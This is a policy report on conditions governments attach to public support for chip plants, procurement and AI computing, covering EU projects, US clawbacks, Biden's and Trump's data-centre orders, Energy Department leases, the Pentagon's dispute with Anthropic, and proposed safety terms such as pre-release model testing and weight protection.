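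One member state then coordinates a joint description of the whole scheme, which ran to 561 pages for the second microelectronics project. The European Commission's competition department reads this and the companies' own papers, then sends each company questions through its national government. One company received five sets, totalling 60 to 70 pages. In an extreme case, the first questions came 14 months after the documents went in. The Commission approves all the companies together, so the slowest one holds up the rest. This stage can take a year and a half. Formal approval usually follows within weeks, but national auditors may then check individual purchases before paying. The whole process can take four to five years from first idea to payment.

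Schmitz and colleagues group the drawbacks into perverse outcomes, adverse selection and workarounds. Their example of a perverse outcome is a semiconductor company that threw away a batch of good test products because selling them might have counted as mass production, which ends the subsidies. The innovation rule also discourages leading firms. An interviewee explained that TSMC would have to do something more advanced in Europe than it does in Taiwan, and Tesla left a battery project for similar reasons.

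Adverse selection means that firms get through the process because they are good at paperwork. A semiconductor company estimated that taking part cost it €700,000 to €800,000, including one employee working on nothing else for a year and a half. That is under 0.1% of a €1 billion subsidy but 7 or 8% of a €10 million one. Several small firms dropped out, and one supplier's general manager said the company would have had to hire two people. The process also burdened governments, though unequally. One national official described people who had been through it as "damaged for life". Only Germany, France and, once, the Netherlands have coordinated a project, and a Spanish plan for one on solar power failed because officials did not understand the process well enough.

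The workarounds include the German letters that let companies start early at their own risk. An executive said the investments would be "dead" without the letters, so companies evidently valued speed enough to start before they were sure of approval.

The Commission's competition department claims that its reviews saved taxpayers €9 billion on the first seven projects. That would be a large saving for the paperwork involved, but the department was assessing its own work, and the figure leaves out the value of investments that came late or not at all. The interviewees were also biased, since most applicants would like funding to be easier to get, and the study has no comparison group. Some of the delay came from a shortage of Commission staff and the decision to approve companies together, and a government could change both without dropping any conditions.

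The European projects had almost none of the requirements Klein complained about. They did not ask companies to hire union labour, provide childcare or forgo share buybacks. They were still much slower than the CHIPS programme, because companies had to prove in advance that they needed the aid and that their projects were novel. Speed seems to depend more on the kind and timing of conditions than on the number of social goals.

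Strategic arguments did not loosen these rules either. When the Commission revised them in 2021, it expanded the reasons for such projects to include Europe's "open strategic autonomy", meaning less dependence on other powers. It considered relaxing the innovation requirement but kept it, and introduced the clawback for companies that earn more than they forecast. A Commission official told Schmitz and colleagues that the Americans had copied this clawback under the name "upside sharing".

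### Rules and discretion in government buying

Ordinary government purchases provide better data than industrial subsidies, because agencies sign thousands of similar contracts and stricter rules often start at a set contract value. Researchers can compare contracts just below and just above that value, which should differ little except in the rules. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

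Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker (2026), in *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies*, studied purchases by the US military. Officials must advertise a contract on a government website if they expect it to exceed $25,000, although they can make exceptions, including for national security. The sample was about 86,000 contracts worth between $10,000 and $40,000, signed from 2015 to 2019. The researchers corrected for two problems: officials sometimes shrink a purchase to stay under the threshold, and advertising changes the price, which determines whether a contract falls above or below it.

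Advertising raised the number of bids by about 60% and cut prices by 6%, or roughly $1,500 on a $25,000 contract. The winners were 14% less likely to be small businesses and 60% farther from the buyer. But the probability of a cost overrun rose by 7% and that of a delay by 8%. Most of this deterioration came from different firms winning, rather than from the same firms doing worse work under competitive pressure, and it was concentrated in services and complex purchases. The military would save an estimated $104 million a year, or 1.5%, if it advertised nearly all simple purchases and few complex ones.

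These results give some support to officials who choose a firm directly for a difficult job. But the study measured delay from the completion date that the parties agreed on at signing, so it leaves out any time that advertising the contract added beforehand. It also covers no large weapons contracts.

In an earlier paper, *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement* (2022), Carril studied a broader set of rules, using contracts from all federal agencies between 2006 and 2016. Officials can use simplified procedures, with fewer rules and less oversight, for contracts below a certain amount, which the government raised from $100,000 to $150,000 in 2011. Contracts between those two amounts then had 32% lower cost overruns and 7% shorter delays, about $2,800 and six days on average. Using a model, Carril estimated that complying with the full rules cost $12,800 per contract, around a tenth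 of the value of a contract this size. The model also implied that officials who acted in their agency's interest handled more than 82% of purchases, which is why giving them more discretion improved results.

Officials chose the size of some contracts to avoid the rules, and lighter rules led them to buy things they would otherwise not have bought. The contracts before and after 2011 therefore differed somewhat. Carril argues that this probably makes his estimate too small, since the extra purchases should be of lower quality if oversight does any good.

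Calvo, Cui and Serpa (2019), in *Oversight and Efficiency in Public Projects*, reached a similar conclusion from 262,857 federal projects. Closer oversight increased delays by 6.1 to 13.8% and cost overruns by 1.4 to 1.6%. It did the most harm when the contractor was new to government work or the job needed a lot of labour, and it sometimes helped when contractors were experienced or the work was machine-intensive. The two studies are only partly independent, because both examine the simplified purchasing rules in overlapping federal data.

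European research is less favourable to discretion. In Hungary, a reform let officials choose suppliers more freely for contracts below a certain value. Szucs (2024), in *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement*, found that prices rose, officials chose less productive contractors, and firms with connections benefited. Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus (2025) examined Czech construction contracts around reforms in 2012 and 2016 and found that limiting discretion lowered final prices. Baránek and Titl (2024), in *The cost of favoritism in public procurement*, estimated that favouritism added 0.36% to total procurement spending. The harm was smaller on contracts that the EU helped fund and therefore supervised.

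The most likely explanation for the difference is how far the public can trust the officials, but competition also matters. *Rules, Discretion, and Corruption in Procurement* (Decarolis, Fisman and colleagues, 2025) used Italian data on firms and officials under investigation and found that negotiated awards were linked to corruption only where officials had restricted competition. The paper suggests that agencies could keep the benefits of discretion by combining it with competition. Security exceptions, however, often give officials more discretion while reducing the number of bidders.

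### Whether clawbacks change what firms do

A government can also pay quickly and check afterwards, if it is willing to take the money back. Most research on this concerns American states that pay companies to create jobs.

California scrapped its enterprise zones in 2013 after research showed they had produced no net job growth, according to NBER's *Local Tax Incentives for Job Creation*. The California Competes Tax Credit replaced them. Companies that receive it agree to create a certain number of jobs over five years and keep them for three more. They report every year, and the state tax authority can recover the credits if they fall short.

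California scores applications for its California Competes Tax Credit, so economists can compare companies just above and just below the cutoff. Hyman, Freedman and colleagues (2022) found in *Firm Responses to State Hiring Subsidies* that winners expanded in California, particularly in disadvantaged areas, with no strong evidence that they had moved the jobs from other states. In *Discussant Comments on Hyman et al paper on California Competes Tax Credit*, Bartik (2023) calculated from their estimates that the credit cost about $10,000 per job and led companies to create 82% as many jobs as they had proposed for the site, though he cautioned that these were short-run effects. Neumark, Freedman and colleagues (2023) found in *A Hiring Incentive that Works* that each subsidised job raised the number of people working in the neighbourhood by close to three.

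Subsidies with annual checks and a clawback can evidently change what companies do, but the research does not isolate the clawback's effect. California also began choosing companies by their potential to create jobs, and that may have influenced the results more than the threat of repayment.

States do sometimes recover money from companies that miss their targets. The Maryland Department of Commerce lists its recoveries by company. Under Armour, the sportswear company, received $2 million and fell 344 jobs short, so it had to return $4,000 for each missing job, almost $1.4 million in total. Mosaic Learning, a training company, missed its targets and repaid its whole $300,000, though the state waived the interest. Maryland can do this without much harm to itself because it does not depend on any of these companies.

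Other states have been less strict. Nonprofit Quarterly describes a Texas agreement in which officials cut the number of jobs required one day before the deadline. It also cites a 2016 state audit in New York, which found that staff regularly lowered job targets afterwards to match what companies had done. Jensen and Thrall (2021) requested contracts from the Texas Enterprise Fund, which gives cash grants to companies that expand in the state. They found that firms that had renegotiated their targets were more likely to fight disclosure. Good Jobs First's *Money-Back Guarantees for Taxpayers* (2012) reported that a tenth of major state subsidy programmes did not require companies to report their results.

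### Which conditions slow a project

The conditions most likely to cause delay are those that a company must meet before it can sign, start building or be paid.

| Condition | Likely effect on speed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of need and novelty before approval | Months or years | Interviews on European projects |
| Environmental review before construction | Possibly years | Warning by the Commerce Secretary |
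| Full purchasing rules and oversight | Delays roughly 6 to 14% longer | Two studies of US federal contracts |
| Detailed work, training or childcare plans | Small for large firms, serious for small ones | Company interviews and the CHIPS dates |
| Reports and outside monitoring | Little or none | An experiment in Peru and the California credit |
| Limits on buybacks and dividends | Probably none | Reasoning only |
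| Repayment after a breach | Little before work starts | The California credit |

Peru provides the best evidence that monitoring need not slow construction. Lagunes (2017) randomly chose half of 200 district governments to receive letters warning that a civic group, supported by the national anti-corruption agency, was watching particular public works. Costs fell substantially in those districts. EGAP's *The Oversight of Corruption and Inefficiency in Local Public Works in Peru* reports that 85% of the monitored works were completed, against 87% of the others, and that officials did not seem to have shifted the waste to unmonitored projects. Reporting can still deter some applicants. A few European companies withdrew when they learned they would have to file progress reports for years.

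Limits on payouts to shareholders should not delay building a factory, because a company needs no approval to forgo payouts. The limits may discourage companies from applying for support, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues about defence contracts, but none of these studies tested this.

When a technology is uncertain, Schmitz recommends relying less on detailed tests in advance and more on milestones, repayable advances and evaluation afterwards. He thinks the EU often does the opposite, reviewing innovation heavily before approval and imposing weak discipline later. He also prefers simple published thresholds, like the content and labour rules in the Inflation Reduction Act, because a company can work out for itself whether it qualifies.

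That advice is sound for firms the state can punish without seriously harming the country. It is riskier for a company like Intel, because a government that thinks the country depends on a firm may never demand its money back. The government has the most bargaining power before it signs, so if it gives up prior conditions for speed, it may never get the company to meet the later ones either. Paying by milestone is a reasonable compromise, since the company can start work while the state keeps the unpaid money. Other CHIPS recipients met the deadline for every milestone they were paid for, although they had negotiated those deadlines themselves.

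The ranking of conditions by how much delay they cause is more reliable than any of the figures. The best studies cover contracts worth less than a typical house, and the evidence on billion-euro projects comes from interviews. A shortage of auditors with security clearance or a single slow permit could matter more for a chip factory than the average effect found in small federal purchases. The American studies of oversight are also of little use for judging conditions on wages or profit sharing, because they compare whole sets of purchasing rules and cannot isolate the effect of any one rule.

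## Conditions attached to public support for AI computing

A state that pays for a chip factory mostly worries about whether the company will finish it, whom it will employ and whether the technology will reach a rival. An AI data centre adds another worry, because the systems trained there could harm the public, for example by helping criminals attack a power grid. A government that helps to provide the computing power could ask for a safety obligation in return, meaning a duty on the developer to test, secure, report on or limit its systems. In January 2025 the US government decided to impose such obligations for data centres on federal land. Six months later a new president withdrew the terms, citing national security as his predecessor had.

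### What governments provide and what they ask for

Public compute support is any public money, land, loan, permit or machine time that gives someone computing power for AI. Governments ask for very different things in return.

| Form of support | Example | What the recipient gives in return |
|---|---|---|
| Machine time | State supercomputers in the US, UK and EU | An approved project |
| Federal land | Energy Department sites | Rent, restoration of the land, American ownership |
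| Federal loans | Energy Department loans for power plants | Repayment, and limits on other federal support |
| Faster permits | The US executive order of July 2025 | Nothing beyond meeting the entry test |
| Chip money | The US research awards of July 2026 | A minority shareholding |

Computing time mostly goes to researchers and small companies, while other forms of support help companies that build or supply large data centres. The Energy Department can lend up to 80% of the eligible cost of a power project for up to 30 years, but Congress has restricted borrowers' use of certain other federal help for the same project. A company that rents federal land below the market price may therefore have trouble also getting a loan.

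### Biden's terms for data centres on federal land

President Biden signed the order *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office. He told the Defense and Energy Departments each to find at least three sites, if possible, and lease them to companies for "frontier" data centres, which could train a model roughly as good as the best of the time. The companies would own the buildings and were to aim to start construction by January 2026 and reach full capacity by the end of 2027.

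Two of the ten lease terms Biden listed were safety obligations. Owners and operators would have to sign a memorandum of understanding with the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, a small body of government testers. The memorandum would provide for joint research and evaluations of the models on the site, to assess "national-security or other significant risks". It would cover any model that a company developed, acquired, modified, ran or stored there, so a developer could not avoid it by training a model elsewhere and moving it in.

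The testing term was broad but weak. Biden did not say what would happen if a model did badly, so a company could have had its model tested and released it anyway. A memorandum of understanding is also usually not enforceable in court. The data centre's owner or operator had to sign it, and this might be a property company renting space to an AI developer. That company may have no right to give government testers access to its tenant's model.

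The other safety obligation was firmer. Companies would have to follow technical standards for protecting their buildings, equipment and model weights, the numbers produced by training that a thief would need to run the model. The institute and its parent agency would help choose the standards. The Defense Department had a year to write regulations on protecting the computing hardware at its sites, with penalties for breaches, and the Energy Department was to impose much the same rules. Biden set no penalties for companies that were slow to carry out testing.

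Several other terms served security. Companies would have to report their investors and exclude any that the two departments objected to. They would have to offer their models to the government for national-security work at market rates or better, and buy, or plan to buy, a suitable share of their most advanced chips from American factories. Biden also wanted each data centre to have enough new clean power to match its use hour by hour, and to offer spare computing capacity to small firms. Companies would pay all costs, including a fair rent.

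Labour standards were a weaker condition than these. Biden made them one of 16 criteria for choosing companies, alongside finance, energy efficiency and experience, and listed prevailing wages, apprenticeships and project labour agreements as examples. A company with a poor labour plan could still be chosen if it did well on the other criteria, and the ten lease terms did not include wages.

The departments had to require each of the ten terms only as far as this was consistent with national defence, national security or the public interest. An official could have used the security argument that led to the testing term as a reason to leave that term out.

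### What Trump put in their place

On 23 July 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's order in a single sentence of *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). He did not replace the lease terms. His order contains nothing on testing models, protecting weights, clean power, labour standards, foreign investors or American chips.

The Commerce Department is to launch an initiative to support "qualifying projects". The support could include loans, grants, tax incentives and promises to buy what a project produces. Agencies are to speed up permits and offer federal land. A project qualifies if it has at least $500 million of committed investment, adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand, protects national security, or is designated by one of four cabinet secretaries.

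Trump's order defines a data centre project as one that needs more than 100 megawatts, so every such project qualifies by size alone. Qualifying on national security grounds matters for the factories, pipelines and power equipment that data centres depend on, some of which would otherwise be too small. The order does not define protecting national security, and a company that qualifies on those grounds takes on no duty in return.

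The 2024 chip plant law let projects skip environmental review if federal financial help covered no more than 10% of the cost. Trump's new order sets a much higher limit for data centres. Officials presume that a review is unnecessary if federal financial help covers less than half of the cost. A $2 billion chip plant could have received a $200 million grant without a review, whereas a $2 billion data centre could receive almost $1 billion. The presumption covers only financial help, so a lease of federal land can still require a review.

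Both presidents cited national security but described different threats. Biden wrote that building AI at home would "help prevent adversaries from gaining access to, and using, powerful future systems", and that the government needed to evaluate the risks of those systems. Testing and guarding models is part of the defence against those dangers. Trump described data centres as essential to national security and promised to build them quickly by "easing Federal regulatory burdens". If the danger is falling behind a rival, every requirement that takes time also harms security.

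That difference matters more than how often a president mentions security, because an official who fears a dangerous model has a reason to ask for safety obligations that an official who fears only losing a race lacks. The difference is not absolute, since Biden also wanted speed and hoped to issue all the construction permits by the end of 2025.

The first order fits the strengthening hypothesis, since Biden used a threat to justify demands on model security that would have been hard to justify by jobs or growth. The second fits erosion rather than substitution, because Trump dropped security terms along with the social ones. The security argument does not explain the change by itself in either case, since it was present under both presidents. Trump also removed childcare and profit-sharing terms from some chip agreements in the same period. A Democratic successor would probably have kept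 the testing term.

Biden's terms were also never tested in practice. The departments were to announce winning companies by the end of June 2025, but the Energy Department did not invite proposals for its four chosen sites until after Trump revoked the order.

### What the Energy Department asks of its tenants

The four sites are Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. All date from twentieth-century nuclear programmes. The department picked them from a list of 16 it published in April 2025, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026).

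Most of the money is supposed to be private. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* invited proposals for leases at its Idaho site that would be "solely funded by the applicants". The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) says the leases allow 6 to 18 months to get permits and finance, one or two years to build, and at least ten years to operate.

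The U.S. Department of Energy's most detailed lease requirements are those for Oak Ridge, in *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025). They preserve many, but not all, of Biden's concerns in another form.

| Biden's term | Kind | Closest equivalent in the Oak Ridge request |
|---|---|---|
| Government evaluation of models | Public-interest | None in the general lease requirements |
| Protection of weights and buildings | Security | The department's security rules for the site |
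| Reports and limits on investors | Security | Majority American ownership, disclosure of foreign ties, continuing reviews |
| Models offered for national-security work | Security | None in the general lease requirements |
| American-made chips | Partly security | Bidders say which materials will come from abroad |
| New clean power, matched by the hour | Public-interest | New generation, with particular interest in nuclear and geothermal |
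| Labour standards | Public-interest | An appendix on workforce considerations |
| Company pays all costs and a fair rent | Financial | Company pays; its return to the government is a leading criterion |
| Target dates | Delivery | Company proposes a schedule and milestones |

The rules on foreign ties are the strictest in the request. A bidder must certify that nobody in the project is an "entity of concern", a category from the CHIPS and Science Act that includes companies on the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. It must disclose its own foreign connections and those of every participant, and report changes within 15 business days for as long as the lease lasts. The department reviews the project throughout and can require a person or company to leave, or end the lease. The company cannot appeal against its review decisions. These continuing reviews, with the threat of losing the site,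 are full conditions on the support, though bidders might treat majority American ownership as only an entry requirement.

Before the department signs, a company must show that it can pay for the whole project, which has to be viable without any federal contribution except a loan. The company must also provide a bond to cover demolition and restore the land at the end, and officials may monitor the restoration for more than five years. The department ranks the return to the government and the company's finances as the most important criteria, and the description and plan of the project as the least important.

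The general requirements contain no duty to test AI models or protect their weights. The closest provision bans activities that harm the health and safety of workers or the community. A lawyer might try to stretch this ban to cover a dangerous model, but it appears among rules about land use and site security. Officials may enter the property at reasonable times, but this lets them inspect the building, not the software running in it. The department notes that its list is not exhaustive and that it can add requirements in negotiation, so a particular lease could go further.

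No company has had to accept these terms at Oak Ridge. Pounds reported in August 2026, in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*, that the department had turned down the proposals it received, at least for now, to concentrate on finishing leases at Paducah and at Portsmouth in Ohio.

The Paducah project is much further along. The U.S. Department of Energy asked for offers in November 2025 (*U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects*, 2025). It planned to judge them on technological readiness, finances and permitting plans, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE seeks proposals for AI data centers at Paducah*. In July 2026, the department announced that the investment company Brookfield will develop and run a 1.8-gigawatt campus and that the power company NextEra will supply it (*Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable,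 Affordable Energy Access*, 2026). The partners expect to invest more than $100 billion of private money.

Biden would have required new clean power for such a campus, but NextEra plans 2 gigawatts of natural gas plants and up to 2.6 gigawatts of batteries. At Savannah River, the engineering company Amentum is negotiating a lease for a data centre that would also start with gas and move to nuclear power later.

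One public-interest aim survived the change of president, the promise that other customers will not pay for the data centres' electricity. Biden made it a criterion for choosing companies, and Trump has a Ratepayer Protection Pledge. The department presents the Paducah plan as consistent with the pledge because the site would have more generation and storage than the campus needs. The margin is smaller than the announcement suggests, because batteries only store power. The new plants would exceed the campus's demand by 0.2 gigawatts, or about 11%, and only when all of them are running. But Kentucky's Public Service Commission still has to approve the power agreement, which gives customers a check that does not depend on the administration.

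This aim survived and model testing did not, probably because higher electricity bills would reach voters within months. The harm from an untested model is uncertain and could affect people far from Kentucky, so local politicians have little reason to insist on a test.

Removing conditions has not yet led to an earlier completion date. Brookfield and NextEra expect to finish in 2031, four years after Biden's target for the sites he planned. That target was ambitious and nobody tried to meet it, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much delay his terms would have caused.

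As a group, the leases fit substitution better than Trump's order does. Officials ask detailed questions about foreign owners and almost none about what a tenant will run on its machines. This is partly because Congress had written the ban on entities of concern into law, as it had the limits on expansion in China that outlasted most of Intel's other conditions, while model testing existed only in an executive order. But the department chose some of the security terms itself, so the law does not explain all of the difference.

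The state also has less bargaining power here than its ownership of the land suggests. A company that pays a fair rent and all its own costs receives little or no subsidy. It mainly gains a site with power lines, water and a willing landlord. If officials asked for much in return, the company could build on private land.

### Shared machines and the Genesis Mission

Governments have more control over the terms of use when they own the computers, since users pay little or nothing and the government can withdraw access. So far, governments have mostly used that control to decide who can use the computers.

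The US National Science Foundation opened a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024, with other federal agencies and private companies contributing computing time, data and software. It serves researchers and educators based in the United States, including some small companies that already hold federal grants. An early priority was research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. This priority favored people who study safety, but it did not place safety obligations on developers of powerful models.

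Britain's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips, and the Dawn machine in Cambridge. When the government announced its plans for these machines in 2023, it promised its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, priority access to them. British public computing therefore supports safety mainly by giving the state's own testers access to powerful machines. This access does not oblige companies to submit their models for testing, and no general British law does either.

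The European Union's AI factories are centres built around publicly funded supercomputers, and they give priority to European start-ups and smaller companies. The planned gigafactories would be large enough to train much bigger models. The main safety obligations come from the EU's AI Act and apply regardless of who owns the computers. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

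A European official who gives a developer access to a gigafactory can therefore rely on the AI Act, a general law with penalties, even if the access agreement does not mention safety. Weakening the Act's duties would take new EU legislation, whereas Trump needed one sentence to end the duties Biden had imposed. But the Act does not apply to AI systems that are only for military, defence or national-security purposes, so a developer could avoid some of its safety obligations by serving only a defence customer.

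Terms on shared machines would also have little effect on the most powerful models for now, because the leading developers train on clusters of a hundred thousand chips or more, many times the size of Isambard-AI. Losing access would end a university team's project but would not hinder a company with its own data centres.

The Genesis Mission, by contrast, includes those companies. Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 to combine the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data with advanced AI, and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The following month, the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, most of them technology companies.

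Trump's order requires the department to set strict rules for outside partners. Officials must vet the people who use the system, and partners must meet standards on cybersecurity, classified information, privacy and export controls. The department must also settle who owns the resulting inventions. These rules protect the government's data and machines from outsiders, but they do not address whether a partner's own model could be dangerous to the public, which Biden's testing term was supposed to establish.

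Genesis is the clearest example of security conditions increasing while safety obligations remain absent, but it is weak evidence that the first caused the second. Laboratories that also work on nuclear weapons normally vet their users, and nobody seems to have proposed a testing requirement that the security rules then displaced.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026, unlike in the cases so far, a supplier set safety conditions on the Pentagon's use of its product. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, refused to let the military use them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. After months of negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk in March under two different laws, an unprecedented step, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Trump banned its products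 across the government, and Hegseth ordered military contractors to stop doing any business with it.

Hegseth argued that the restrictions could compromise military operations, and he and Trump accused Anthropic of endangering American lives with ideological posturing. Anthropic replied that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. It said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business.

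The courts have disagreed. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk under one of the laws, along with the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. She found that Anthropic's products were not a meaningful threat to national security and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She wrote that the "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" for punishing critics (Dent, 2026, *Judge rules that the Pentagon's Anthropic ban was 'illegal and baseless'*).

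On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and found it reasonable to treat the refusal as a risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. Anthropic said it was considering its options, including asking the full court to review the decision.

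The majority's concern is serious. Commanders need to know when a tool they rely on will stop working, and elected officials have a better claim than a company to decide how the armed forces fight. But the Pentagon could have met that concern by buying from another supplier. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that Lin's ruling left it free to do so. Lin objected to the government using other powers to punish the company for its terms.

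In this dispute, officials went further than the erosion hypothesis predicts. They treated the firm's safety limit as a security threat and penalised the firm for keeping it. Other developers that sell to the military now have a financial reason to avoid such limits.

This is only one case, and politics may explain much of it. Lin thought the government was punishing a critic, which would make the security argument an excuse, while the appeals court thought it was sincere. The dispute also concerned two particular uses, so it is not evidence that the Pentagon would reject every safety term. A requirement to guard model weights, for example, would have no downside for the Pentagon and would protect its own systems.

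Biden's order could have led to a similar conflict. He wanted tenants on federal land to offer their models for military and intelligence work "with appropriate safeguards", but did not say whether the company or the government would decide which safeguards were appropriate. A developer that objected to a particular use would have had to settle that question with the government, which was also its landlord.

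Bargaining power again explains much of how the government treated Intel and Anthropic. The government thought it could not do without Intel and released the company from most of its obligations. It was willing to impose a penalty that cost Anthropic billions, believing it could replace the company.

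## How safety obligations could be attached to computing support

A government could require developers that receive supercomputer time to test models before release, protect model weights, report incidents promptly and give outside evaluators access. It could also keep the right to suspend that time. Hardly any public programme does so. Such terms are not especially hard to write, but the US Commerce Department made several of Intel's surviving conditions meaningless by changing one definition, so the value of such obligations depends largely on the details.

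### Precise terms and cheap checks

Biden's lease terms called for model testing but did not specify what should follow a bad result. A better clause would name the evaluators, set a testing period and specify what the developer cannot do during it. President Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) suggests a length for that period by inviting developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. A funder could make this access mandatory. It should also let the developer go ahead after 30 days unless the evaluators have reported a serious danger in writing. Otherwise, a short-staffed agency could delay a company that had kept all its commitments.

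The clause also has to define release. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns in *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) that companies' internal use of their own models can create risks that governments struggle to see. The 30 days should therefore end before the developer sells the model or its own staff start relying on it. The duty should also cover any model the developer trains, modifies or runs on the public machine, as Biden's did.

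To protect model weights, a funder can borrow existing security standards. *Special Compute Zones*, a paper from the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, lists several, including the top level of the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors. IFP doubts that these would stop the best state-backed hackers, so it adds background checks on staff and regular "red team" exercises, in which government experts try to break in. The operator of a public machine can also easily check its network records for large transfers. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so copying it out in one go would leave an obvious trace. The exercises are still necessary because a thief could copy the model in small pieces.

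Evaluators need a defined kind of access, because someone who can only chat with the finished product cannot see what the model does without its safeguards. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed specific requirements in his Secure AI Act in July 2026. According to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), at least 21 days before releasing a model, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and code-breaking, the weights, configuration files and software needed to run it.

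| Obligation | Illustrative term | Cheap to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Working access for named evaluators 30 days before first use outside testing | Whether access came on time | Whether the tests would reveal every serious danger |
| Protection of weights | A named security standard and a yearly break-in exercise | Large transfers off the public machine | Copies on the developer's own servers |
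| Incident reports | A report within 72 hours of any employee learning of theft, serious misuse or loss of control | Lateness, once the incident is known | Incidents that the company hides |
| Outside evaluators | Weights, supporting software and a version without safeguards | Whether the evaluators could run the model | Whether it is the same model the company later releases |
| Suspension | The operator can stop the developer's jobs within a day of a breach | Almost everything, from the machine's own records | Work that the developer moves elsewhere |

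Some attractive obligations would be hard to enforce. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed that developers devote a minimum share of their computing to transparent safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, observes that outsiders can detect and count computing, and that a cloud provider can see whether a customer is training a model or running one. It is harder to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, and the same experiment may do both. A funder can therefore enforce a duty that begins at a certain number of chip-hours much more easily than one that depends on the purpose of the work.

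### Who can change the terms

Commerce could not remove the limit on Intel's expansion in China because Congress had written the limit and its duration into law, whereas Trump could end Biden's testing requirement with one sentence. A safety obligation needs the same protection as the limit on Intel, so a statute should say whom the obligation covers, what it requires at a minimum and when it ends. Naming the obligation in a statute is not enough, since Intel's worker commitments were also named in one and that did not protect them.

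Test methods have to change as models do, so they should be set in the agreement or by an expert body. Warner's bill, for example, defines a covered model by what it can do and leaves the evaluations to a NIST-based board, which would reassess them periodically. The board could still narrow the duty by choosing easy tests, but it would have to do so for the whole industry rather than for one favoured company.

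An agency will want to amend agreements, sometimes for good reasons. Under the 1958 law on defence contracts, Congress gets 60 days' notice of the largest commitments. A similar rule for computing could require an agency to give the legislature 30 days' notice and publish the new text before weakening any safety obligation. The body that runs the tests should also have to sign the amendment, because the agency providing the support usually wants the project to succeed. A notice period would also have stopped Texas officials from cutting a company's job target one day before its deadline.

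The state should provide support in stages, as Commerce still does with chip companies other than Intel, and keep the right to claw back what it has already delivered. The AI Now Institute's *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* recommends making clawbacks automatic and proportional to the breach. Companies would have to use independent data, not their own statements, to prove compliance. Repeated breaches would end the support, trigger repayment with interest and bar the company from future help.

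Automatic penalties, like Maryland's charge for each missing job, suit officials who want to avoid a dispute with a strategic company. But an automatic penalty would not have protected Intel's conditions, because a company that meets a rewritten definition is not in breach. The institute's proposal therefore depends on the rules for amending conditions.

Secret projects should carry the same obligations as open ones unless a published list shows which have changed. Auditors with security clearances can check these projects, as the Truman Committee did in closed session, but somebody has to tell them to look at safety. An agreement should also specify how many of the developer's staff will get clearance to read and answer the findings, which Warner's bill leaves open.

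Any exception to the safety obligations needs an end date. The one-year limit on most urgent federal contracts is a better model than powers tied to a declared emergency. For computing time, the limit can be much shorter, perhaps 60 days, with a new signed justification for each renewal.

### Why machine time changes the bargaining

A state that has paid for a factory may harm itself by taking the money back. But computing time reaches the developer hour by hour, so the state can withhold any hours it has not yet delivered. If it suspends a developer for ten days, the country risks ten days' progress on one AI model, while the operator can give the chips to the next researcher in the queue. In terms of the earlier model, the penalty causes little security loss and the state recovers something useful immediately, so the threat of suspension is believable.

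The penalty can also start small and grow. It doesn't require anyone to go to court, and the developer can end it at any time by complying.

Even a short delay can matter to a developer. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, modelled a 100-megawatt American data centre over twelve years. Opening a year late cost the centre about $550 million, roughly $1.5 million a day, or 5.5% of its value. The model rests on many assumptions and describes the opening of a new building rather than a pause in one project, but it helps explain why a company might fear losing time more than paying a fine.

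This advantage disappears when the state gives everything at the start. Once a data centre is running, the state can no longer withhold the building permit. It might be able to end a lease, but it would then be closing a campus it had called vital to the nation, the same problem that arises with factories. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that governments able to shorten approval times have considerable freedom to shape their bargains with developers. Officials should therefore have developers sign the obligations before granting approval.

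Governments can also make access to new chips conditional on safety obligations. Developers replace their chips as better ones appear, so the condition would apply again at each upgrade. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) argues that the current shortage gives the US government greater leverage over how companies use advanced chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes letting companies obtain the latest chips only if they join a regime in which they give notice of large training runs, describe their security, report large data centres and share safety test results.

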